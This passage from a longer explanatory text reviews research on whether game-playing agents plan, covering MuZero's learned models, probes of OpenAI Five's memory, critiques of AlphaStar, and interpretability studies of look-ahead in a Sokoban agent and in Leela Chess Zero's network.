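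The model's short predictions were almost perfect for the agent's own behaviour, but errors grew steadily as the sequences approached ten steps, or five in Breakout. The researchers also tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This seriously limits planning, because a search can't reliably discover a better strategy if the model underestimates its value.

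To see how much the model could contribute by itself, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated values from random play inside the model. They compared searches with the usual priors and searches that gave all actions the same prior:

- In Lunar Lander and Breakout, search with equal priors failed completely. In Cart Pole, it worked to some extent, but much less well than with the true simulator.
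- With the usual priors, search improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than the true simulator did. In Breakout, it did not beat the policy network.

Removing the value network makes this a harsher test than normal play. The complete MuZero agent did better with search than without it in all three tasks throughout training. Still, the experiment shows that the policy network saves time by pointing to good moves and also keeps the search where the model's predictions can be trusted.

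MuZero's hidden state does not have to represent what is on the screen, but this does not seem to be the main cause of these limits. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations, most agents learned faster and the models became slightly more accurate, but the overall effects of search stayed the same.

### How far planners with learned models look ahead

Errors that grow with every predicted step put a practical limit on search depth. *HaM-World* (2026) measured this limit with a planner for simulated control tasks. Before each action, the planner samples 128 sequences of six actions and uses a learned model to predict their rewards. It scores each sequence by

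r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ⁵·r₅ + γ⁶·V

where V is the estimated value of the state after the sixth action. It then samples new sequences close to the best 16 and repeats the process for six rounds. Finally, it carries out the first action and starts planning again from the state that actually results.

Raising HaM-World's planning horizon beyond about 6 to 14 steps lowered the return on three of four tasks and made planning 3.2 to 4.6 times slower. Longer plans were not better because of errors in the model's predictions. In a task that involves spinning an object with a finger, the prediction error rose from 0.72 after three steps to 2.53 after seven. HaM-World's model had a lower error than the models of two other agents on all four tasks at three and five steps, but it did not have the lowest error on any task at 20 steps.

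The agents had only 100,000 steps of experience, and the researchers trained each one three times per task, so 14 steps is not a general limit. Jiang and colleagues had found that the best planning depth increases with the amount of data, and a more accurate model should support longer plans. AlphaZero's simulator makes no errors however many moves it plays ahead, so computation and the number of possible moves limit how deep AlphaZero can search.

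Replanning after every action also makes a short search more useful than its depth suggests. A planner that looks six steps ahead can act sensibly for thousands of steps, because each new search starts from the latest real observation, so prediction errors don't build up, and V estimates the value of everything beyond the sixth step.

### What search can and cannot discover

The earlier bridge example shows how search depends on its model and value function. The bridge needs 100 planks, only the finished bridge earns a reward, and this time there is no discount. Suppose an agent searches ten steps ahead but has never finished a bridge, and its value function rates all unfinished bridges equally. With 100 planks to go, every sequence it searches ends with an unfinished bridge, so the search gives it no reason to lay the next plank.

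With eight planks left to place, an agent that knows the rules, as AlphaZero does, can find the finished bridge in its search and complete it for the first time. MuZero would probably fail, because it learns from recorded play which actions bring rewards, and no recording includes the reward for finishing the bridge. However, if the value function has learned that 90 planks are better than 80, either agent can build the bridge from the beginning with a much shallower search.

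Search adds to a policy learned from past games because it can put together a sequence of actions that the agent has never carried out. It can only use actions and outcomes that its model represents, which for AlphaZero are legal moves and board positions. Unless the sequence reaches the end of the game, the search can identify it as good only if the value function reliably estimates what follows.

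Even with a perfect model, search does not make up for a value function and policy applied to situations unlike those they were trained on. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them in mazes of a different design. With the learned model, more search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. With the true simulator, search helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores still levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

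## Did OpenAI Five and AlphaStar plan, or only react well?

When OpenAI Five attacked a tower, it may have been carrying out a plan to destroy it, or only dealing whatever damage it could in the next few seconds. Berner and colleagues raise this question about their own agent. It is hard to answer from matches alone, because the reward function gave the agent a reason to hit a tower even if it never represented the tower's fall. Two-thirds of the reward for a tower arrived gradually as the tower lost health, and the last third when it fell. Before OpenAI's adjustments, removing a tenth of an outer tower's health earned each hero as much reward as gaining 25 gold.

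A planning agent looks ahead internally, whereas a purely reactive one has only learned which actions tend to work in which situations. Both can carry out the same attack, so researchers at OpenAI examined the internal workings of OpenAI Five's network.

### Reading forecasts from OpenAI Five's memory

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) searched for plans in the agent's LSTM memory. They reasoned that a plan should be detectable there, because little else could keep the agent's actions consistent over long stretches of a game.

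Researchers trained probes, small networks that predicted later events from the state of OpenAI Five's LSTM. Some predicted which places a hero would reach or which enemy buildings it would help destroy. Others predicted which of its own team's buildings would fall or how much reward would come from kills. Training the probes did not change the agent.

For events such as the fall of a tower, the correct answer at step t was

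y_t = max(γ·y_{t+1}, x_t)

where x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The label is thus close to 1 just before the event and smaller the further away the event is. Raiman and colleagues set γ to 1 − 1/900, which gives a discount horizon of 900 steps, or two minutes.

| Time until the event | Label |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 0.47 |
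| 5 minutes | 0.08 |
| 14 minutes | 0.001 |

An output of 0.61 can mean that an event is certain to happen in a minute or that it has a 61% chance of happening right now, so these outputs are not ordinary probabilities.

Since training data arrived in 34-second segments, most segments ended before the event. The researchers solved this by bootstrapping, as they did for the value function. Suppose a tower will fall in 60 seconds and the segment ends in 20. At the end of the segment, the probe correctly predicts 0.72 for an event 40 seconds away. The label for the present is that prediction multiplied by the discount for 20 seconds, or 0.85 × 0.72 = 0.61.

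Raiman and colleagues then tested the probes on 1,000 games of self-play. They counted a prediction as positive if it exceeded a threshold chosen using 4,000 other games. They measured recall, the share of actual events that the probe predicted, and the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best around version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last version, 56,000. As training went on, the probes also made their first correct predictions further in advance. They concluded that OpenAI Five planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

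### An attack called off

The researchers also ran the probes on the two games against OG, the world champions. In the second game, the probes predicted that OpenAI Five's heroes would attack a tower at the top of the map. 27 seconds later, the heroes had approached it, and the probes also predicted an attack on another tower, on the left side of the enemy base. Another 36 seconds later, an enemy hero came to defend, and the probes stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

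Berner and colleagues describe a similar case from the first game. As two heroes attacked a tower, the probe's output for each of them rose. It fell back to zero when human players chased them away. Half a minute later, the tower fell anyway to the computer-controlled soldiers that both sides send out. The drop in output was still correct, because the probe predicted whether a given hero would take part in destroying the tower, not whether the tower would fall.

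In both cases, it looks as if the agent dropped a plan when circumstances changed, but a good forecast would look the same. A commentator who sees a defender arrive will stop expecting the attack to succeed, despite having no influence on it.

### Forecast or intention?

Being able to predict an event from OpenAI Five's memory does not establish that the agent intended it, because the probes also predicted events that it was trying to avoid. Its memory contained information about which of its own towers the enemy would destroy. Another probe predicted deaths, and in one scene from the OG games its output indicated that a hero would soon die, then declined as the hero escaped its pursuers.

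Training would favour storing such forecasts in the network's LSTM even if they played no part in choosing actions. The policy and the value function share this LSTM, and the value function's estimate of future reward depends on which towers are likely to fall on either side, since each is worth several points.

Some of the information may also have been in the agent's current observation. Five heroes walking towards a damaged tower will probably attack it, and the agent observes both the heroes' positions and the tower's health. Raiman and colleagues report no comparison with a probe that received only the current observation, so it is unclear how much the memory added. Their probes also had several layers, so they could have computed part of the forecast themselves. The problem is worse in an earlier demonstration. OpenAI (2018) presented a prediction of a hero's position six seconds ahead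 as insight into the model's planning, but much of that can be predicted from the direction in which the hero is walking.

The game state can also help keep the agent's actions consistent, because it reflects what the agent has already done. This weakens the argument that only the memory could do so. Once the heroes have reached a tower and damaged it, attacking it is often still the best choice at the next step, so a reactive agent can complete the attack, just as the bridge-builder rewarded for every plank can complete a bridge.

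All this evidence is correlational. Nobody changed the supposed plan inside OpenAI Five to see whether its behaviour changed. If the memory contained a plan to attack the top tower, replacing that information with the pattern for the middle tower should have sent the heroes to the middle. Researchers have since made such changes in other game-playing networks, but for OpenAI Five, planning is still only inferred from the forecasts. The inference is reasonable for attacks that all five heroes join, because the five copies of the network have to converge on one target. But the copies also receive nearly identical observations and may converge for that reason.

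### Why 90 seconds and 14 minutes are compatible

Raiman and colleagues used probes to read certain events from OpenAI Five's memory 30 to 90 seconds in advance. The agent's final discount horizon was 14 minutes, at least nine times as long, but this is a different measure that determines how much weight later rewards get in training.

An agent can respond to distant rewards without representing the events that will produce them. For example, it may have learned to value a lead in gold because such leads usually end in victory many minutes later. A probe for which tower will fall next, and when, would not detect this, because the network can value the lead without containing that information.

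The probes also had a limited range, because their labels shrink for events further in the future. The label for a tower that falls in five minutes is only 0.08, and at 14 minutes it is practically zero. Even if OpenAI Five had a detailed plan for the next ten minutes, these probes would probably have missed it. Ninety seconds is therefore not an upper limit on how far ahead the agent looked.

One output, the prediction of the winner, had no discount and reached much further ahead. About 18 minutes into the first game against OG, it rose to 95%, and OpenAI Five won 20 minutes later. Such a forecast doesn't require any idea of how the game will be won. Human spectators make similar forecasts after a team has killed three opposing heroes in a row, as OpenAI Five had just done.

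### OpenAI Five's style of play

Before these experiments, in June 2018, OpenAI Five was giving up gold to group its heroes and attack towers, which gives a team control of the map. OpenAI took this as support for its belief that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon". However, the agent was also rewarded for destroying towers. In the published reward function, destroying an outer tower gave each hero as much reward as gaining 375 gold, which could make up for the lost gold as soon as the tower fell.

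A later change in style looks more like foresight, because the agent began to hold back in order to be stronger later. According to Berner and colleagues, it at first focused on large fights rather than accumulating resources. It won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but it couldn't recover if it fell behind. Later in training, it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, and when it was behind it avoided fights and gathered gold.

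A change in the rules may explain part of this shift. At first, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, which constantly delivered healing items, so heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have withdrawn. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the agent's high-pressure style to these couriers. In August 2018, about seven weeks into the champion run, OpenAI replaced them with a single vulnerable courier, which made constant attack less attractive. The agent may also have learned to gather gold as a response to being behind. Berner and colleagues say that the style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it.

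Other habits seem short-sighted. The final agent readily used abilities that take a long time to recharge, while human players tend to save them for a better opportunity. The Register (2018) reported that an earlier version sometimes cast powerful spells with few or no enemies nearby. Discounting explains little of this. Under the final settings, a reward in gold two minutes away keeps about 78% of its weight, so waiting that long is better if the later opportunity is worth at least 28% more. But waiting also delays the recharge, so an agent that uses an ability early may get to use it more often. Human players may be too cautious, as they seem to be with heroes that are low on health.

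Against OG, OpenAI Five also paid gold early in the game to bring dead heroes back at once, which professionals rarely do. Player.One's *Open AI Five 99.4% winrate vs humans Dota 2* reports that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, found this unsurprising because AI generally favours short-term gains. A more specific explanation is that the reward function rewarded heroes for gaining gold but did not penalise them for spending it, so a revival did harm only later, by leaving them with weaker equipment. These revivals helped OpenAI Five keep up the pressure and win, so it is difficult to call them a mistake.

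OpenAI Five's behavior around Roshan, a powerful monster that stays at a fixed place on the map, is better evidence that it reacted without planning. Early in training, its heroes were too weak to kill Roshan and learned to stay away, and they still stayed away once they were strong enough. An agent that could work out the result of a fight in advance might have started attacking it, but OpenAI Five needed its designers to give Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that it was sometimes easy to kill.

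### The games OpenAI Five lost

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost to two teams of top professionals. It had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, and OpenAI attributed the first defeat to "high-level strategic pushes" by the humans. The games researcher Mike Cook, quoted in TechRadar's *Pro gamers defeat Elon Musk's AI bots in Dota 2*, thought the bots were very good from moment to moment but seemed bad at large-scale decisions.

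Eight months later, a version trained with eight times as much computation beat the world champions. OpenAI (2019) names the additional training as the major change, and reports that the new version won 99.9% of its games against the old one. OpenAI made this improvement without adding a planning mechanism. The gain may have come from better long-range decisions or from winning more fights early on. In *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team*, Engadget favoured the second explanation and judged that humans were still better at long-term decisions.

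OpenAI then let the public play against the agent for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 different teams. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, but the agent won 99% of the remaining games. So few defeats are weak evidence about whether it planned, especially as some of the players who beat it were professionals.

One team's ten straight wins against OpenAI Five are more informative. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the team relied on split-pushing, which means attacking in several lanes at once to stretch the defence instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a team that found a winning pattern could repeat it against the same opponent. OpenAI Five evidently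 had a weakness against split-pushing and could not work out an adequate response during a game. Such weaknesses were hard to exploit, though, since very few teams won repeatedly.

### The case against strategic reasoning

In *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, the most detailed sceptical reading of AlphaStar, the pseudonymous former StarCraft spectator orthonormal (2019) argues that the agent had a few solid openings and superb control of its units but hardly reacted to its opponents' strategies. On this account, AlphaStar never reasoned as a human strategist might: "If I do this, they could do that, so I had better do something else." Instead, when agents in its training league found a good counter to a strategy, other agents were forced to abandon that strategy, which produced a policy that could act as if it had reasoned about the counter.

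The main evidence was how AlphaStar placed its buildings. No single building matters much, but together they determine how units can move for the rest of the game. In one match, AlphaStar trapped its own new units behind factories. It was playing Terran, a faction that can lift its factories into the air, so it could have let the units out that way. Instead it destroyed a factory and immediately began to rebuild it in the same place, before the units could leave. A reply to the post describes a similar failure. AlphaStar had learned to put supply depots in front of its base and raise them when attacked, as human players do to wall out the enemy. But it left gaps in the wall and raised the depots after the enemy had already run through.

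In 2018, a commenter offered a related explanation of OpenAI Five, but stressed that it was speculative. Dota 2 may have so few realistic strategies, perhaps thousands, that the agent learned each of them by brute force during its enormous amount of training. Alternatively, the agent may have been far below human level at long-term planning and won through its precise control of the heroes. Similarly, Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers it mostly correct that the first AlphaStar to beat professionals, in December 2018, won through superhuman speed and accuracy.

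### How strong is the sceptical case?

Some of the evidence against AlphaStar proved weaker than it first appeared. Readers found that a version from the middle of training had played the match with the factories, although the final version was not much stronger and may well have made such mistakes too. A commenter who had written that AlphaStar never scouted its opponent's buildings withdrew the claim after seeing examples, but maintained that it scouted poorly. orthonormal had written that AlphaStar practically never beat the very best players. AlphaStar then won four of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion. In the game it lost, it built only units suited to stopping an early attack and kept building them even when Serral's late-game units were destroying its armies.

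A lack of practice, rather than an inability to plan, could explain that last failure. orthonormal points out that the league's agents for Zerg, the faction Serral plays, had settled on early attacks, so their opponents in the league rarely practised against a strong Zerg army late in the game. OpenAI Five may likewise have had little practice against split-pushing. Poor play in unfamiliar situations does not rule out look-ahead either, since MuZero searches and its model is also unreliable for actions it rarely takes.

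The alignment researcher Paul Christiano challenged the argument's central premise, that this kind of training cannot produce causal reasoning. He argued that causal reasoning is one more type of computation, which training could produce as it does others. His example was AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, whose policy network plays Go at a professional level without search, even in positions that never came up in training. He asked what distinguishes this from reasoning. Another commenter objected that the network had learned from the results of searches, while AlphaStar had not. Christiano thought that search during training made learning perhaps ten times faster but did not change what a network could learn.

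Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI Five did not rely on rote memorisation. It had trained only with copies of itself, yet it could play alongside human teammates without further training, which surprised OpenAI. Raiman and colleagues found that the network came to represent actions with similar functions in similar ways, although they chose the pairs of actions in advance, knowing them to be alike. Both findings suggest that the agent had learned something general about the game, but a reactive policy can generalise too, so they don't show that it looked ahead.

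Christiano's argument establishes that a network without search could learn to plan, but not that AlphaStar or OpenAI Five did. AlphaStar's blunders show that it sometimes failed to account for obvious consequences, but a player can plan an attack competently and still place buildings very badly. More match results would not settle the question, because in familiar situations a policy trained on millions of games can choose the same moves as a player who reasons them out.

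## Can a network that runs no search learn to look ahead internally?

Researchers have found internal look-ahead in networks that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, and in a chess program's policy network, which learned from the results of tree search. In both cases, researchers altered the suspected plan inside the network, and its choice of moves changed. Nobody carried out this test on OpenAI Five.

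### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable long before it ends. Researchers therefore often use Sokoban to test planning.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), an agent with no built-in model or search, on 900,000 computer-generated levels. Its network has an LSTM memory, like OpenAI Five's, but the memory forms a grid, with a separate set of numbers for each part of the board. At each update, the same rule changes every square's numbers, based mainly on the existing numbers for that square and its neighbours. The main version has three such layers, runs the whole stack three times before each action, and keeps the results for the next action.

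The agent received a reward of 10 for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Each level ended after at most 120 steps, and γ was 0.97, which gives a discount horizon of 33 steps. After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of levels it had not trained on. An agent designed to predict the results of its actions with a learned model solved 84%.

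Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, expecting a planning agent to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and play better when given more time to compute. DRC did all three. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. To test the effect of extra computing time, the researchers made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, but the network kept running, and success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A plain LSTM without the grid did not improve.

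### Why extra thinking time helps

Extra time helps the agent avoid pushes that bring an immediate reward but make a later push impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built 200 levels with this kind of trap. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Their DRC agent solved none of these levels at its normal pace, but solved the vast majority when it had to stand still for some steps first.

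In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in ordinary levels. Their DRC agent solved some levels only if it first stood still for six steps. Without those steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early in these levels.

They also found that the agent sometimes gains time to compute on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these detours begin in the first five steps of a level, and making the agent stand still for six steps eliminated about 75% of the early ones. The researchers then retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps it spent on both stayed roughly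 constant. This suggests that training reinforced most of the detours because the extra computation improved later moves.

### Reading a plan from the network

Better play after a delay could also come from some slow computation other than planning. Bush and colleagues therefore defined planning by what happens inside the agent. By their definition, an agent plans if it

- forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions,
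- evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences, and
- is influenced by them when it acts.

This does not require a separate model of the environment, so a model-free agent can qualify.

They guessed that a Sokoban agent would store its plan square by square, and looked for two pieces of information about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** from which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
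- **Box push direction:** in which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The researchers found the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level.

They then trained linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. The smallest probes received the 32 numbers that one layer stored for a single square and had 160 parameters, too few to compute a plan on their own. For comparison, other probes received the board instead of the network's memory.

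The table shows approximate F1 scores for probes that received a patch of nine squares, either from the second layer's memory or from the board. A perfect score is 1. The scores apply to each of the four directions.

| Information | From the agent's memory | From the board |
|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Agent approach direction | 0.86 | 0.35 |

Probes that received only one square of the memory did almost as well on box pushes, scoring between 0.91 and 0.93. The network therefore stores the plan for each square at that square's place in its memory.

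Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stored its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". They used probes with access to a whole layer of memory to predict which action the agent would take one to ten steps later. These probes did only slightly better than probes given the board. The plan is more like a set of directions, one for each square, than a list of actions in order.

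The researchers drew these arrows after each round of computation and could see plans forming. Chains of arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious but impossible route and then switched to a longer one that worked. In others, the agent changed which box it would push to which target. When the agent stood still for five steps, the arrows came to match its later behaviour more closely.

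The corrected routes are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They are selected examples, so evaluation has weaker support than the other two parts of the definition.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the plan influences behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the agent's memory so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and the start of the long route had an arrow pointing along it. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

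The experiment used 200 levels in which the agent had two ways to walk and 200 in which it had two ways to push a box. The control was to add random patterns of similar strength to the memory. The table gives the success rates.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking route, arrows from probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Walking route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
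| Box route, arrows from probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, so simply disturbing the network can make the agent take the long way. The arrows worked much more often, especially in the third layer. In the corridor levels, adding suitable arrows took the place of thinking time and let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed.

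These were simple levels made by hand, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in difficult standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect in 49% of cases on average. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without obviously trapping the box. Changing the agent's planned walking direction worked much less often, in 7% and 21% of cases. The plan seems to consist mainly of box routes, and the walking follows from them. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

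Using a probe for box directions, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They closely followed the original training set-up, in which γ = 0.97 gives a discount horizon of 33 steps. A network can thus represent a plan longer than its discount horizon. A reward 50 steps away keeps 22% of its weight, and finishing the level earns ten times as much as placing a box, so finishing in 50 steps still counts for more than placing a box immediately.

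### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of this process to the network's individual weights. The DRC's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels store parts of planned routes. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

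To check this, they erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. The solve rate dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

Suppose a box has to move right along a straight corridor to a target. The network builds the route as follows:

1. Weights that respond to the board put high numbers in a "box right" channel on a few squares next to the box and next to the target.
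2. Other weights copy these numbers to neighbouring squares. One set extends the route to the right from the box, and another extends it to the left from the target, until the two parts meet. Weaker connections between channels allow the route to turn a corner.
3. If there is a wall in the way, the network puts a negative number there. The weights that extend routes also spread this negative number back along the route and erase it, leaving room for another.
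4. If two routes for the same box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and the one with the higher number wins.

The researchers tested the last step in a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. This stabilised longer routes and let the agent, which had trained only on 10×10 grids, solve a level on a 40×40 grid. This targeted improvement is good evidence that their description of the circuit is right.

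This also explains why thinking time helps. A route grows by only a few squares in each round of computation, so a long one takes several steps to complete. In the corridor levels, the agent has to move before the route growing from the far end reaches the entrance, unless someone makes it wait.

The weights that extend a route encode where a box ends up after a push, and the negative numbers mark moves that walls block. Together they form part of a model of Sokoban, even though the training was model-free.

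### Does the Sokoban agent search?

Researchers disagree about whether this process is a search. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not do this. They could not find a value for each plan in DRC's memory, and thinking time did not help more in levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

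The circuit they described a year later fits their definition of search better, because it can hold two routes for one box and select between them. But its evaluation is crude, because the numbers on a route do not reflect its length, even though every step reduces the reward. The circuit tends to select short routes because they connect the box and the target sooner, and the researchers could use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

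Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless argue that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They regard the numbers on the routes as a learned value function that differs slightly from the training reward because it omits the penalty for each step. The term is defensible, since the circuit does construct and compare routes to targets. However, the agent's "goal" is to connect boxes with targets on the current board, and the experiments provide no evidence of a more general aim that it could pursue outside Sokoban.

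### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program based on AlphaZero's method that normally combines a network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network by itself, using a version trained to predict the results of searches by an earlier Leela network. The results therefore show how much look-ahead a policy can learn from search, not what it would learn from rewards alone. DRC is better evidence for Paul Christiano's view that networks can learn to reason ahead without search during training.

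Leela's network has a rating of over 2,600 on the chess website Lichess when it plays without search. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a similar network on position evaluations by the chess program Stockfish and reached a similar strength. Such networks arguably approach grandmaster level without any search during play, but they might rely on a huge number of learned shortcuts instead of looking ahead. For example, a network could learn that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed, without representing what happens next.

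Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 Lichess puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has only one winning move. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. They asked whether the network already represents the third move when it chooses the first.

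Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer. It keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares. This structure allowed three kinds of test.

For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela's network on both boards and copied the activations for one square, in one layer, from the changed board into the run on the original. If the winning move then became much less likely, those activations had contained something the network needed.

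In the tenth layer, the square where the piece lands on the third move was unusually important. Copying its activations had an average effect equivalent to reducing the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 of the other squares in each puzzle was, on average, equivalent to a reduction from 50% to 37%.

**Attention-head ablation.** One attention head often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. The researchers set the strength of that connection to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

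Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In the example, rook heads could connect h4 with the squares the rook would attack from there. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the matching heads from passing on information about what the piece could do after the third move. This made the winning move less likely by at least the same amount in 60% of these puzzles.

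A probe given the destination of the first move predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the high accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned, not on the probe alone.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. This evidence covers only difficult puzzles that the network solved, not all its play. The tests also examined only the best line in each puzzle, so they could not show whether the network compares several lines.

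### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Probes identified the seventh move's square better than chance but with low accuracy, and Cruz considers this near the network's limit.

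In some puzzles, the head that passes information back from the third move also passes it back from the fifth. Its role depends on the pattern of moves, for example whether the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved. It responds to the same patterns whether they occur early or late in a line, so the network seems to have learned a mechanism it can reuse at different distances.

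Cruz then selected 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly divided between two good first moves. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This suggests that future moves in both lines influence the network's decision, which is closer to search than following a single line would be. However, Cruz could not determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

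### When the network finds the winning move but plays another

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of cases in which a network with a look-ahead mechanism does not act on what the mechanism finds, contrary to what the evidence from Leela might suggest.

They determined which move Leela's network would choose after each layer if the later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", an intermediate layer already favoured the winning move, but the full network played a different one. They selected difficult puzzles in much the same way as Jenner and colleagues, which left 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required the network to find the rest of the solution once the first move had been played.

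Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate and 87.3% have a solution that involves giving up material. In 68.3%, the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. In 97.0%, the network's own value estimate is higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it plays.

The intermediate layers may find sacrifices by luck, since a weak, aggressive player will sometimes find one without calculating it. These layers prefer aggressive moves and play much worse than the full network, which is rated 2,268, compared with around 1,000 for the middle layers.

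Sandmann and colleagues checked this by repeating the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important. Removing the single connection that passes information back from it again had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still favored the winning move after the squares last exchanged information, so the final processing step replaced that move in most cases. The network may have found some of these winning moves by luck, but its look-ahead was generally working normally.

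The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding it. Using Stockfish's measures of features such as king safety and threats, they found that the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. When they changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

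With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 and failed 129 that it had solved before. Random changes of the same size helped much less. This is good causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it doesn't prove that the change only uncovers solutions the network has already found. The changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves more often than ordinary games do, so a bolder network will solve more of them even without better look-ahead. The researchers do not yet know exactly how the network implements the preference, and they tested its causes in only one network.

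Leela's training would have taught the network to play the winning moves if these positions had come up. When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses to produce training data, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. The positions probably never came up, and safe play is sensible in most others. With enough search, the complete Leela program still finds the winning moves, but the last layer's bias toward safe moves makes this take longer.

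A network may therefore contain a working planning mechanism that does not determine its choice. To predict what an agent will do, researchers need to find both the mechanism and when other parts of the network override it. A blunder such as AlphaStar's badly placed factories also does not prove that no part of the network had represented the consequences.

### How far these plans reach

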